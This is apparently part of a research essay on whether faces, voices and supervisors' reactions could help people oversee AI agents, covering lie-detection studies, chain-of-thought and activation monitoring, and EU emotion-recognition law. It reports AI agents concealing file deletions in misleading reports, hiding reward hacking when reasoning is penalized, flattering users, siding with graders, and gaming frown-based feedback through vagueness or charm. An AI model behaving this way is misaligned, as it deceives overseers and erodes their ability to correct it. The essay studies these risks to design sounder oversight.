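This result depends on the design of the scenarios. Every simulated user had unspoken needs and would answer questions for up to 20 turns, so persistent questioning worked well. Real people often mean "ok" when they say it, and would tire of an assistant that never believed them. An assistant that could tell a sincere "ok" from a doubtful one would therefore be more useful to them than the experiment suggests.

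Other research has found that speech models rely too heavily on words. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models performed close to chance when only the tone of voice could reveal the speaker's emotion. A possible reason, according to studies it cites, is that the models' early layers represent tone but their middle layers, which concentrate on the content of speech, gradually suppress it. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attributed 43.3% of errors in one kind of spoken dialogue to misread vocal cues.

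Some systems convert speech to text before passing it to the language model, which loses the tone of voice. Counting sounds such as "um" in an automatic transcript may be an unreliable substitute, according to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026).

Backchannels are a particular problem because the same word can encourage the speaker to go on ("yeah!") or question what they just said ("yeah?"). In *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning*, Qian and Skantze (2026) trained models to match recordings of backchannels with the telephone conversations they came from. The best model ranked the right recording in the top 10% of candidates 40% of the time with one previous turn of the conversation, and 50% of the time with five. Interpreting a supervisor's "mhm" may therefore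 require knowing what was said several turns earlier. Qian and Skantze say it is unclear whether current speech models understand the nuances of users' backchannels.

Newer voice systems restore some of the simultaneity that text removes. ChatGPT's new voice mode acknowledges users while they are still speaking, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026). OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes GPT-Live-1, which became available to outside developers in September 2026, as able to listen and speak at the same time. That would let a supervisor say "wait" at item six while the model is still reading out the plan. The Hear2Act results come from two small, older models, so they cannot settle whether such a model would slow down at a doubtful "mm".

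### Avatars that respond to faces

Some AI systems have a moving face and receive video of the user. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine of these avatar systems respond to what people leave unsaid, using *UUBench*, a benchmark they released in November 2026 as a preview of unfinished work. Each system had to reply to 216 short clips of people talking.

Annotators noted what each person in a clip seemed to want, such as reassurance, and which words, sounds and movements supported that interpretation. Other AI models then described the clip and the avatar's reply. An automated judge, Jev, used these descriptions to give two kinds of score, both from −3 to +3. One was for how natural, appropriate and human the reply looked and sounded, and the other was for how well it met the need behind each type of cue. For the second kind, zero means an ordinary reply, which is fitting when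 the cue calls for nothing special. A negative score means the avatar misread the cue or missed something it should have responded to.

All nine systems scored above zero for overall quality, with averages from 1.01 to 2.03. They were weaker at responding to users' cues, especially visual ones.

| Type of cue | Clips with this cue | Range of average scores across the nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the utterance, such as a question or complaint | 214 | −0.10 to 1.24 |
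| Prosody | 209 | −0.03 to 0.67 |
| Emotion in the voice | 203 | −0.14 to 0.59 |
| Laughs, sighs and similar sounds | 20 | −0.07 to 0.68 |
| Facial behavior | 95 | −0.32 to −0.02 |
| Gaze | 214 | −0.34 to −0.08 |
| Head movements | 132 | −0.35 to −0.13 |
| Arm and hand gestures | 132 | −0.32 to −0.13 |

Every system averaged slightly below zero on all four types of visual cue, which suggests mostly unremarkable replies rather than frequent serious misreadings. This includes Emma, the system with the most human-looking behavior, so a realistic face does not guarantee that an avatar responds to the user's expressions.

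In one clip, a man talking about quitting his job says "I'm dead", and an avatar made by the company Tavus asks whether he is joking. The avatar missed his distress, even though Tavus had the highest overall score for responding to unspoken needs.

The scores do not show whether a system failed to detect an expression or detected it and replied badly, a distinction Hear2Act was able to make for voices. Pan and colleagues have also not yet compared the judge's scores systematically with human ratings, so differences of a few tenths of a point could reflect how the judge scores lowered eyes or a tilted head.

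The clips came from existing video collections, so the people in them were not reacting to the avatars. UUBench therefore tests sympathy for someone telling a story more than it tests correction.

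## Would nonverbal signals help catch a misaligned AI?

Suppose an AI system could read every frown and doubtful "mm" correctly. It would misunderstand its supervisor less often. But an AI can also understand what its supervisor wants and still pursue something else, because training has rewarded something else. Reading people better does not fix that, so the case for nonverbal signals as a safeguard against misaligned behavior needs its own argument. It has three premises:

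1. Supervisors often sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is.
2. Text loses that sense, because people type only what they can put into words and think worth sending.
3. If the sense got through, someone would act on it in time.

If all three hold, text lets through errors that a face or a voice would have stopped.

The second premise has the most support. In the experiment by Stiber, Taylor and Huang, some participants didn't mention an error until the robot asked whether things were going well, and developers often delete an agent's bad code without comment. The first premise is plausible, since most people can remember feeling uneasy and being able to explain why only later, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the robot challenge where clips stopped just before the outcome, viewers could already say whether they expected a bad outcome. Whether the third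 premise holds depends on what has gone wrong and who receives the signal.

### Four ways to lose the budget

The request to clean up the old files can go wrong in at least four ways, and a supervisor's unease would be more useful in some than in others.

In the first case, the agent misreads "old" as "unopened for six months" and writes that rule into its plan. Because the supervisor heard about the audit last week, they can feel doubt before they remember why. All three premises can hold here, and a doubtful look can prompt the question that saves the budget.

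In the second, the agent takes a visible shortcut. Training has rewarded it for freeing disk space, so it plans to delete the largest files first without checking whether anyone uses them. A supervisor who reads that step may well react to it. But a crude shortcut is fairly easy to describe, so the supervisor is more likely to type an objection, and supervision through text misses less of the reaction.

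The reaction is also less useful to the agent, which learns from it only that the supervisor has noticed this step. The agent might drop the step or look for a less conspicuous way to free the same space. The coding agents that broke explicit constraints showed that typed objections have the same weakness. A reaction to a shortcut is most useful when it reaches someone who can stop the agent or change its training.

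The person watching an AI may also not be the person who would object to what it does. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests how often agents game their tasks, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example. An agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The other team had reason to frown, but a supervisor who saw only the freed space might have been pleased.

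A third possibility is a flaw that the supervisor cannot see. Suppose the agent moves the budget into a compressed archive, the archive is damaged, and the agent's report lists 214 files as safely stored. The agent may have made an honest mistake, or it may have learned in training that a quick check earns the same approval as a thorough one, which would make the behavior misaligned. Either way, the supervisor has not noticed the error and looks relaxed, so the first premise fails. The robots in earlier experiments also depended on people noticing the error.

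Finally, the agent may conceal what it has done. For example, it might read the note about the audit, delete the budget anyway to free space, and report that it removed "duplicate exports". The better it hides the deletion, the calmer the supervisor will be.

Information theory puts a limit on what anyone can learn from a supervisor's reactions in the last two cases. Let F be whether there is a flaw, E everything the supervisor sees, K what the supervisor already knows, and R all of the supervisor's reactions, typed and nonverbal. The flaw can affect the reactions only through what the supervisor sees and knows, so

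I(F; R) ≤ I(F; E, K)

where I(F; R) is the information, in bits, that the reactions provide about the flaw. If the supervisor would see and know exactly the same things with or without the flaw, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the left. No camera could then find the flaw in the supervisor's face, however accurate it was. Nonverbal signals can recover what a supervisor noticed and did not type, but they cannot add anything that the supervisor failed to notice.

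The argument for nonverbal signals is most persuasive when concealment is imperfect, as it often is. Suppose an agent's earlier reports named every file, but its latest mentions only "unneeded material". The supervisor may feel uneasy without knowing why, and a slow "ye-es" would reveal that unease. The hunch could start an investigation if it goes to a colleague or a separate monitoring system, but if it goes to the agent, it shows the agent which part of its story to improve. And because the vagueness that caused the unease was in the report itself, another reader, or a program that compares reports, could find it without the supervisor's nonverbal signals.

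| Case | Would the supervisor sense trouble? | Would text lose the reaction? | Could the reaction help correct the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Often, if the plan conflicts with something the supervisor knows | Yes, when the doubt is too vague to type | Yes, because the agent is trying to do what the supervisor wants and can ask |
| Visible shortcut | Often, if the supervisor reads the step and knows who would mind | Sometimes, though a shortcut is easier to describe | Partly: it can lead someone to stop or retrain the agent, but tells the agent little about what people want |
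| Flaw the supervisor cannot see | No | There is no reaction to lose | No |
| Deliberate concealment | Only if the agent leaves traces | Sometimes, if the traces cause only a vague unease | Occasionally, if the hunch reaches someone other than the agent |

Nonverbal signals would therefore help most with misunderstanding. Their overall benefit depends on how common each case is. That cannot be determined from the coding logs, because counts based on developers' objections leave out most unseen flaws and successful concealment.

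### How well people detect lies

A face or a voice could also carry information from the AI to the supervisor. Many people believe they would notice if someone lied to them in person, and psychologists have tested this belief for decades.

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined studies in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest.

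Seeing the speaker helped very little. Judges who watched silent video did about as well as chance. Those who heard the speaker were right about 53–54% of the time, with or without video. Those who read a transcript were also within a few percentage points of chance. In Hall and Schmid Mast's study, observers guessing people's thoughts and feelings also gained little from video when they already had sound.

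Accuracy this low is almost useless when lies are rare. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, of which 20 are deceptive, and its supervisor judges them as well as the people in these experiments did. The supervisor would suspect about 9 of the deceptive messages and about 382 of the honest ones. Only 2.4% of the suspected messages would be deceptive, compared with 2% of messages picked at random. Laboratory judges usually know that many of the statements are lies, so real supervisors would probably suspect fewer messages, but they would then also miss more of the deceptive ones.

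One explanation is that liars do not behave very differently from people telling the truth. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming, told less convincing stories and seemed more tense. But many of the signs had little or no connection with lying, including eye contact, which people often name as a giveaway.

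Hartwig and Bond (2011) found in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* that people trying to spot lies mostly judge by the right signs, and that they fail mainly because those signs are weak. In a later meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond estimated that statistically combining several signs could identify lies with nearly 70% accuracy, so people may miss some of the available evidence. However, Luke (2019) argued in *Lessons From Pinocchio* that small samples and selective publication may have made the signs look stronger in earlier research than they are.

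These experiments may also understate what people can detect when more is at stake. Most had volunteers tell minor lies, and DePaulo and colleagues found stronger signs of lying when liars were more motivated to succeed or were hiding something they had done wrong.

Comparing a person's story with independent evidence detects lies better than watching the person does. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had police trainees question people who might have committed a mock theft. Some trainees were taught to ask open questions first and reveal the evidence later, so that a guilty person might contradict facts the interviewer already had. These trainees judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained group. A supervisor can do something similar in writing by asking an agent which files it deleted, then comparing the answer with its command log. A wrong answer would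 show that the agent's report needs checking, but it would not prove deceit, since the agent might have lost track.

### Expressions as generated output

Even the weak evidence from human faces does not carry over to an AI's face. A person who lies has to control a body that also responds to fear, guilt and effort, and this control sometimes fails. A flash of anger during a calm reply is one example of what researchers call "leakage". An avatar has no such body, and software computes its smile just as it computes its words, so the AI can deceive someone without showing any sign of it on the avatar's face.

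In many systems, a virtual character's face cannot reveal anything beyond its words. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) note in *When Words and Bodies Disagree* that programs for animating these characters usually take only the spoken sentence as input and choose movements to match it. If an agent says "I removed the duplicates", such a program produces the same kinds of expression whether or not the sentence is true.

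A system with more information can produce a face that contradicts the words, but it chooses the contradiction. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, 18 short scenes and asked it to specify a speaker's facial movements, gaze, head movements and tone of voice. The scenes covered sarcasm and teasing, criticism or praise the speaker wanted to soften, and feelings the speaker was failing to hide. The researchers varied how much they told the model.

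| What the model received | Scenes where it chose behavior that did not match the words |
|---|---|
| The final sentence only | 4 of 18 |
| The sentence and the preceding dialogue | 12 of 18 |
| The sentence, the dialogue and a description of the situation | 16 of 18 |
| All of these and an explicit label for the kind of mismatch | 18 of 18 |

In all six scenes that called for leakage, the model chose mismatched behavior once it had the dialogue and the situation, although nobody had told it that the speaker was hiding a feeling. It made the speaker look away more often in these scenes than in the others, and it often described the expressions as "suppressed". The model was therefore deliberately composing behavior that people interpret as involuntary. An avatar could use the same ability to look reluctantly honest.

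The chosen expressions also affected how viewers judged a speaker's attitude. The researchers animated some of them and showed 49 people two pairs of videos in which a virtual woman spoke the same words with different behavior. In one pair, she said something positive either warmly or sarcastically, and 43 people thought she had a more positive attitude in the warm version. In the other, she criticized someone in either a cold or a friendly manner, and 46 chose the friendly version.

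In a second experiment, 39 people rated how positive the words themselves were. They rated the same criticism 2.36 out of 5 on average with the cold face and 3.05 with the friendly one. A pleasant face might similarly make a worrying report from an agent sound less worrying. The evidence is limited, because these two experiments used one scene of each kind and the researchers adjusted the animation by hand. Neither experiment tested whether the faces led anyone to believe something false.

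Training can push an avatar's facial expressions further towards those people prefer. In *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate a listener's expressions. The model first learned to imitate real listeners. It then produced four reactions to each clip, and people rated these and the real listener's reaction for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favor the highest-rated reactions over the lowest-rated ones.

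This is a sensible way to build a pleasant conversation partner. In one example, the trained listener shows disgust when the speaker does, while a listener without this training looks happy. But the raters judged only whether a reaction looked empathetic. The method didn't check whether the expression matched what the model had computed about the speaker or what it planned to do. A misaligned AI system with a face like this could still look attentive and concerned, because its training rewarded looking that way.

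Voice may be a partial exception. Some newer models generate speech directly, without writing text first, so their internal processing could conceivably affect their tone or timing. A supervisor could use such a signal only after someone had shown that it accompanies deception in that particular model, and later training might remove it.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

If a liar's averted gaze is useful, it is because the liar did not intend it as a message. In Clark and Fox Tree's terms, the gaze is a symptom, while an avatar's smile is at most a signal. A supervisor looking for something comparable in an AI system needs evidence that the system did not produce for the supervisor to read.

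The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this property monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The simplest such evidence is a record of the agent's commands. If the agent cannot edit the record, it will show that the agent deleted the budget file, whatever the agent writes in its report. But the record does not explain why the agent deleted the file, and in a long session that line might go unread.

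Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, can contain statements that the model leaves out of its final answer, such as "the auditors need this file, but deleting it frees the most space". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehavior would go unnoticed and that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile.

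A training run at Google shows one way to lose the evidence that a model's written reasoning provides. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task. The run was not part of any production model.

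The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

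In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less. Even so, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the penalized run, so its reasoning was less reliable but still useful. If developers found a facial expression that accompanied an avatar's deception and then penalized it, they could expect that expression to become a less reliable sign of deception too.

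Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet. The more control a model has, the more its reasoning could become a signal written for readers instead of a symptom.

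A model's written reasoning may also become less informative without any deliberate concealment, because capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) test models for AISI before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

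These trends have increased interest in a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers need tools to do it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to translate them. The first model turns a list of numbers into a written description, and the second reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first to include as much of the relevant information as possible in its description.

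Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so. A supervisor who read only its answers could have mistaken good behavior in a test for good behavior in general. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a fluent description can still be wrong. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

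A simpler approach is to look for one specific pattern. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it that can work while a model is running (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). Such a detector could respond to a shortcut that the supervisor never sees and the model never mentions.

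According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. They also cannot cover all four ways of losing the budget. If the agent conceals a deletion, it may represent the missing file internally while it writes the misleading report, and a monitor might detect that. But if the agent believes that a damaged archive is sound, there is no hidden knowledge to find, so someone has to open the archive and check that the budget is readable.

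### The missing comparison

A direct test of the original argument would give several groups of supervisors the same agents, some deliberately misaligned. One group would use only text, another would also hear the agent, and a third would see an avatar as well. The researchers would count how many problems each group caught and how often it raised a false alarm. To test signals in the other direction, from the supervisors, they would record the supervisors' faces and voices and pass their reactions to a separate reviewer in only some sessions.

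No published experiment seems to have tested this. The research on lying used human liars, and the robots in the error-detection studies were clumsy or confused rather than deceptive. Anthropic's experiment on permission requests is closer, but all of its testers worked through text. Repeating it with a camera would show whether people hesitated or frowned more often before approving the dangerous command than before approving harmless ones. If they looked equally calm in both cases, the first premise would fail even for a danger displayed on the screen.

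## What are the risks of training and monitoring with people's reactions?

A developer could use camera recordings of people's reactions, such as hesitation before a dangerous approval, to train an agent as well as to run experiments. If every frown counted as a penalty, the agent would learn from reactions that nobody bothers to type. But it could also learn to cause fewer frowns without making fewer errors.

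### Avoiding the error or avoiding the frown

An error leads to a frown only if the agent makes it, the supervisor notices it and the supervisor reacts visibly. Leaving aside frowns about other things, the chance of a frown on any task is

P(frown) = P(error) × P(noticed | error) × P(frown | noticed)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 tasks. The supervisor notices half of them and frowns at 40% of those, which makes 20 frowns. The table shows three ways to halve that number.

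| What changes | Errors | Errors noticed | Frowns | Errors that draw no frown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 50 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| The agent's reports are vaguer, so the supervisor notices half as many errors | 100 | 25 | 10 | 90 |
| The agent is more charming, so the supervisor frowns half as often at errors they notice | 100 | 50 | 10 | 90 |

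All three changes earn the agent the same reward, but only making fewer errors improves its work. Training tends to favor whichever change is easiest to learn, and on a hard task, writing a smoother report may be easier than getting a correct result. If some of the agent's reports happen to mention "unneeded material" instead of naming the budget, and those reports draw fewer frowns, training will make such wording more common, even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone.

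Agents can also influence ratings and typed corrections, but reactions may be easier to influence. Someone writing a correction can decide to ignore an agent's pleasant manner and object to what it did. People have less control over whether they smile. An agent that receives reactions during a conversation could also try several ways of describing a deletion and keep using whichever one relaxes the supervisor.

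### A model that learned to flatter

Training on explicit feedback has probably already caused trouble by rewarding a model for pleasing people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

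OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

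OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report a test of the clicks alone, so how much they contributed to the problem is uncertain. A click is also a deliberate evaluation, unlike a smile. But flattery can make people smile too, and someone who smiles at a compliment has not necessarily judged the answer to be good.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared the results, and those users seemed to like it. A developer can therefore favor flattery by choosing the version that people react to best, even if no reaction enters the training data.

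### Models that side with their grader

A flattering model may simply have picked up habits that people reward. A more capable model could work out what earns reward from its grader, the process that scores its answers, and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

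To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

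Each set described the leadership's preference as well as the grader's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that everyone else likes it too. Its behavior would then change even if it cared only about its users. Making the two preferences conflict removes that explanation for the change.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

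| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests in which the grader and others disagreed about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others.

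OpenAI did not release these versions, and the documents describe grading by an automated program, not by a person's facial expression. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. If a system scored an agent by its supervisor's expression, a reward-seeking agent could try to produce the expression that scores well. Penalizing the agent when developers caught it might not fix this, because the agent might learn only what the grader penalizes in that situation.

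### Persuasion, and text as a filter

An agent could also prevent a frown by persuading the supervisor to accept a bad plan. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. Most conversations were about British policy issues, and people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

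AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI model increased it by about 21 pence.

On policy issues, the AI models seem to have won more through the amount of information they gave than through warmth. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Models limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the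 share of claims that were wrong.

The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but even brief persuasion can be enough to get a supervisor to approve a deletion.

It is unclear whether a voice, or a live view of the listener, would make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In other research they cite, attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on tailoring messages to the recipient. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that AI messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but in 2025 Hackenburg's team found only small effects from personalization.

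A profile also provides less information than a listener's face, because a frown during a conversation can show which argument is failing in time to change it. No published experiment seems to have tested an AI that adjusts its arguments to a listener's live expressions.

These uncertainties are a reason to keep supervision in text. An agent that only writes has no smile or soothing voice to influence its supervisor. In Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella's experiment, viewers rated the same criticism as more positive when it came with a friendly face. Text also hides the supervisor's face, accent and apparent age, so the agent is less able to treat people differently because of them. A supervisor can also stop reading to compare a claim with the command log, which is harder to do while someone is talking.

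Text filters out some kinds of charm, but a supervisor can still be swayed by a long, fluent report full of unchecked claims. The AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no face or voice, and they won by writing a lot, quickly. Spelling and word choice can also reveal much about the person typing.

### Whose reactions a system would misread

A system that penalized frowns would depend on an assumption about what they mean. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the evidence for reading emotions from faces and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but also express anger in many other ways and scowl for other reasons. Software may therefore detect a facial movement without detecting its psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, *Emotion-Detection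 Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

Later research supported them. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* describes an analysis of photographs of actors. The actors used various facial expressions to portray the same emotion, and similar expressions did not reliably convey the same emotion.

Other researchers see more regularity. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to analyze about six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to accompany similar situations around the world, though they did not measure what the people in the videos felt. The two findings are compatible, because a pattern can be real across millions of videos even if one supervisor's frown is weak evidence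 about one plan.

A frown can reflect concentration or a problem unrelated to the agent, as with Candon's player who looked upset because she had lost a life. If a supervisor frowns when reading closely, a reward for fewer frowns would penalize any plan that takes effort to understand. The agent might then learn to leave out details that the supervisor needs.

Errors would also be more common for some people than for others. Parkinson's disease and facial paralysis can limit how much a face moves. Autistic people may express themselves in ways that others misread, and a system trained mainly on people who aren't autistic may misread them too. Someone with a tremor moves the mouse differently, and someone who uses a screen reader may leave no useful record of gaze or mouse movement. People reading in a second language may read a sentence slowly without doubting it. Norms about showing displeasure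 also differ between cultures and workplaces.

These differences would affect whose preferences the agent learned. Suppose one supervisor frowns at 40% of the errors they notice and a colleague frowns at 5%. On average, the same error would bring eight times the penalty under the first supervisor, so the agent would learn mostly from that person. If it could tell the two apart, it might also learn that it can be careless with the more reserved one.

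Adjusting the system to each person would help when people differ in how they usually look, but it could not detect a reaction that someone never shows. It would also require a company to collect detailed recordings of its employees, which the law may not allow.

### What European law allows

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus on AI (2026) added other bans to the Act but did not change this one.

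The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) interpret this ban broadly. It covers inferring intentions as well as emotions, and satisfaction counts as an emotion. It also applies in virtual workplaces and protects contractors and volunteers. But it covers only inferences from biometric data, which here means data about a person's body or physical behavior, including how they type. A system may therefore detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that they are happy.

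The safety exception covers risks to life and health but not to property, so preventing an agent from deleting a budget would not qualify. A company whose AI controls dangerous machinery might have a better case, but it would have to consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

The guidelines do not discuss people who supervise AI, and they are not legally binding. The table applies their examples to a company that wants to monitor the people who supervise AI for it.

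| What the company collects, and why | Likely position under Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|
| Typed corrections, including their emotional tone | Outside the ban, because the content of text is not biometric data |
| Gaze, to check which steps the supervisor looked at | Outside the ban, like eye tracking that checks for cheating in online exams |
| Gaze, to detect anxiety | Prohibited |
| Scrolling and mouse position, to check which steps the supervisor opened | Probably outside the ban |
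| Typing rhythm, to detect frustration | Prohibited |
| Mouse movement, to detect frustration | Probably prohibited, by analogy with typing |
| Face or voice, to detect unease about a plan | Prohibited |
| Signs of fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |

Predicting preferences from gaze and mouse movement, as Chang and colleagues did, is harder to classify, because preferring an answer is less clearly an emotion than being satisfied with it. A company would be safer recording that a supervisor spent two seconds on item six than inferring from those two seconds that the supervisor was unhappy. A program that paused an agent at every frown would also be doubtful, because the pause makes sense only if the frown indicates disapproval.

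The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice outside this ban can still break other laws, including the EU's data protection rules. Crowd workers who rate AI answers may have extra protection. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) forbids digital labor platforms from using automated monitoring to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". This wording is not limited to biometric data, so it might even cover the tone of a typed message. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law.

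Customers have less protection than employees. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call center may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. The Act treats emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk rather than banning it. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A developer may therefore find it easier to collect reactions from the public than from its own trained reviewers. That could increase the risk of flattery, since customers usually have less time and expertise than trained reviewers to check an answer.

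The 2026 amendment could help developers find out whose reactions a system misreads. It lets them process sensitive personal data, such as information about a disability, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. They must meet conditions on security, sharing and deletion, and the amendment does not make a prohibited system legal.

### Review instead of reward

A developer could avoid some of these problems by using reactions only to decide which work a person should check. If the supervisor looked uneasy at item six, the system would flag it, and a reviewer would check the folder to see whether anyone needed the budget. The developer would then train only on the reviewer's finding. A misread expression would waste some of the reviewer's time but would not penalize correct behavior.

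This still leaves the agent an incentive to avoid frowns if reviewers check only the work that drew one, because the agent escapes the penalty for every other error. In the earlier example, halving the frowns would still halve the penalties, whether the agent had become more careful, vaguer or more charming. Random checks change this, as the next table shows, assuming that reviewers find every error in the work they check.

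| What changes | Errors found by checking only work that drew a frown | Errors found by also checking a random 20% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 36 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 10 | 18 |
| The agent's reports are vaguer | 10 | 28 |
| The agent is more charming | 10 | 28 |

With random checks, the agent benefits most from making fewer errors, although vagueness and charm still help it a little. A developer could remove that remaining benefit by training only on a random sample of all the work, where the penalty for an error is the same whether or not anyone frowned. The developer would then use flagged cases only to fix the flagged work. The developer would also have to avoid choosing between versions of a model by how many frowns they cause, because that would again favor vagueness and charm.

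Random checks also help when supervisors rarely show their feelings, because reviewers check everyone's work at the same rate. They help, too, when an agent has talked its supervisor into a bad plan. The supervisor may not frown, but a reviewer who took no part in the conversation can still check the work.

Reward-seeking is harder to deal with, because a model might treat the flagging system as another grader. If the agent couldn't see the supervisor's reactions, it would have more trouble optimizing for them and couldn't adjust its arguments in response. But then an agent that had merely misunderstood couldn't see a frown and ask what was wrong. A separate program could ask the supervisor instead and pass only the typed answer to the agent, though this would add some delay.

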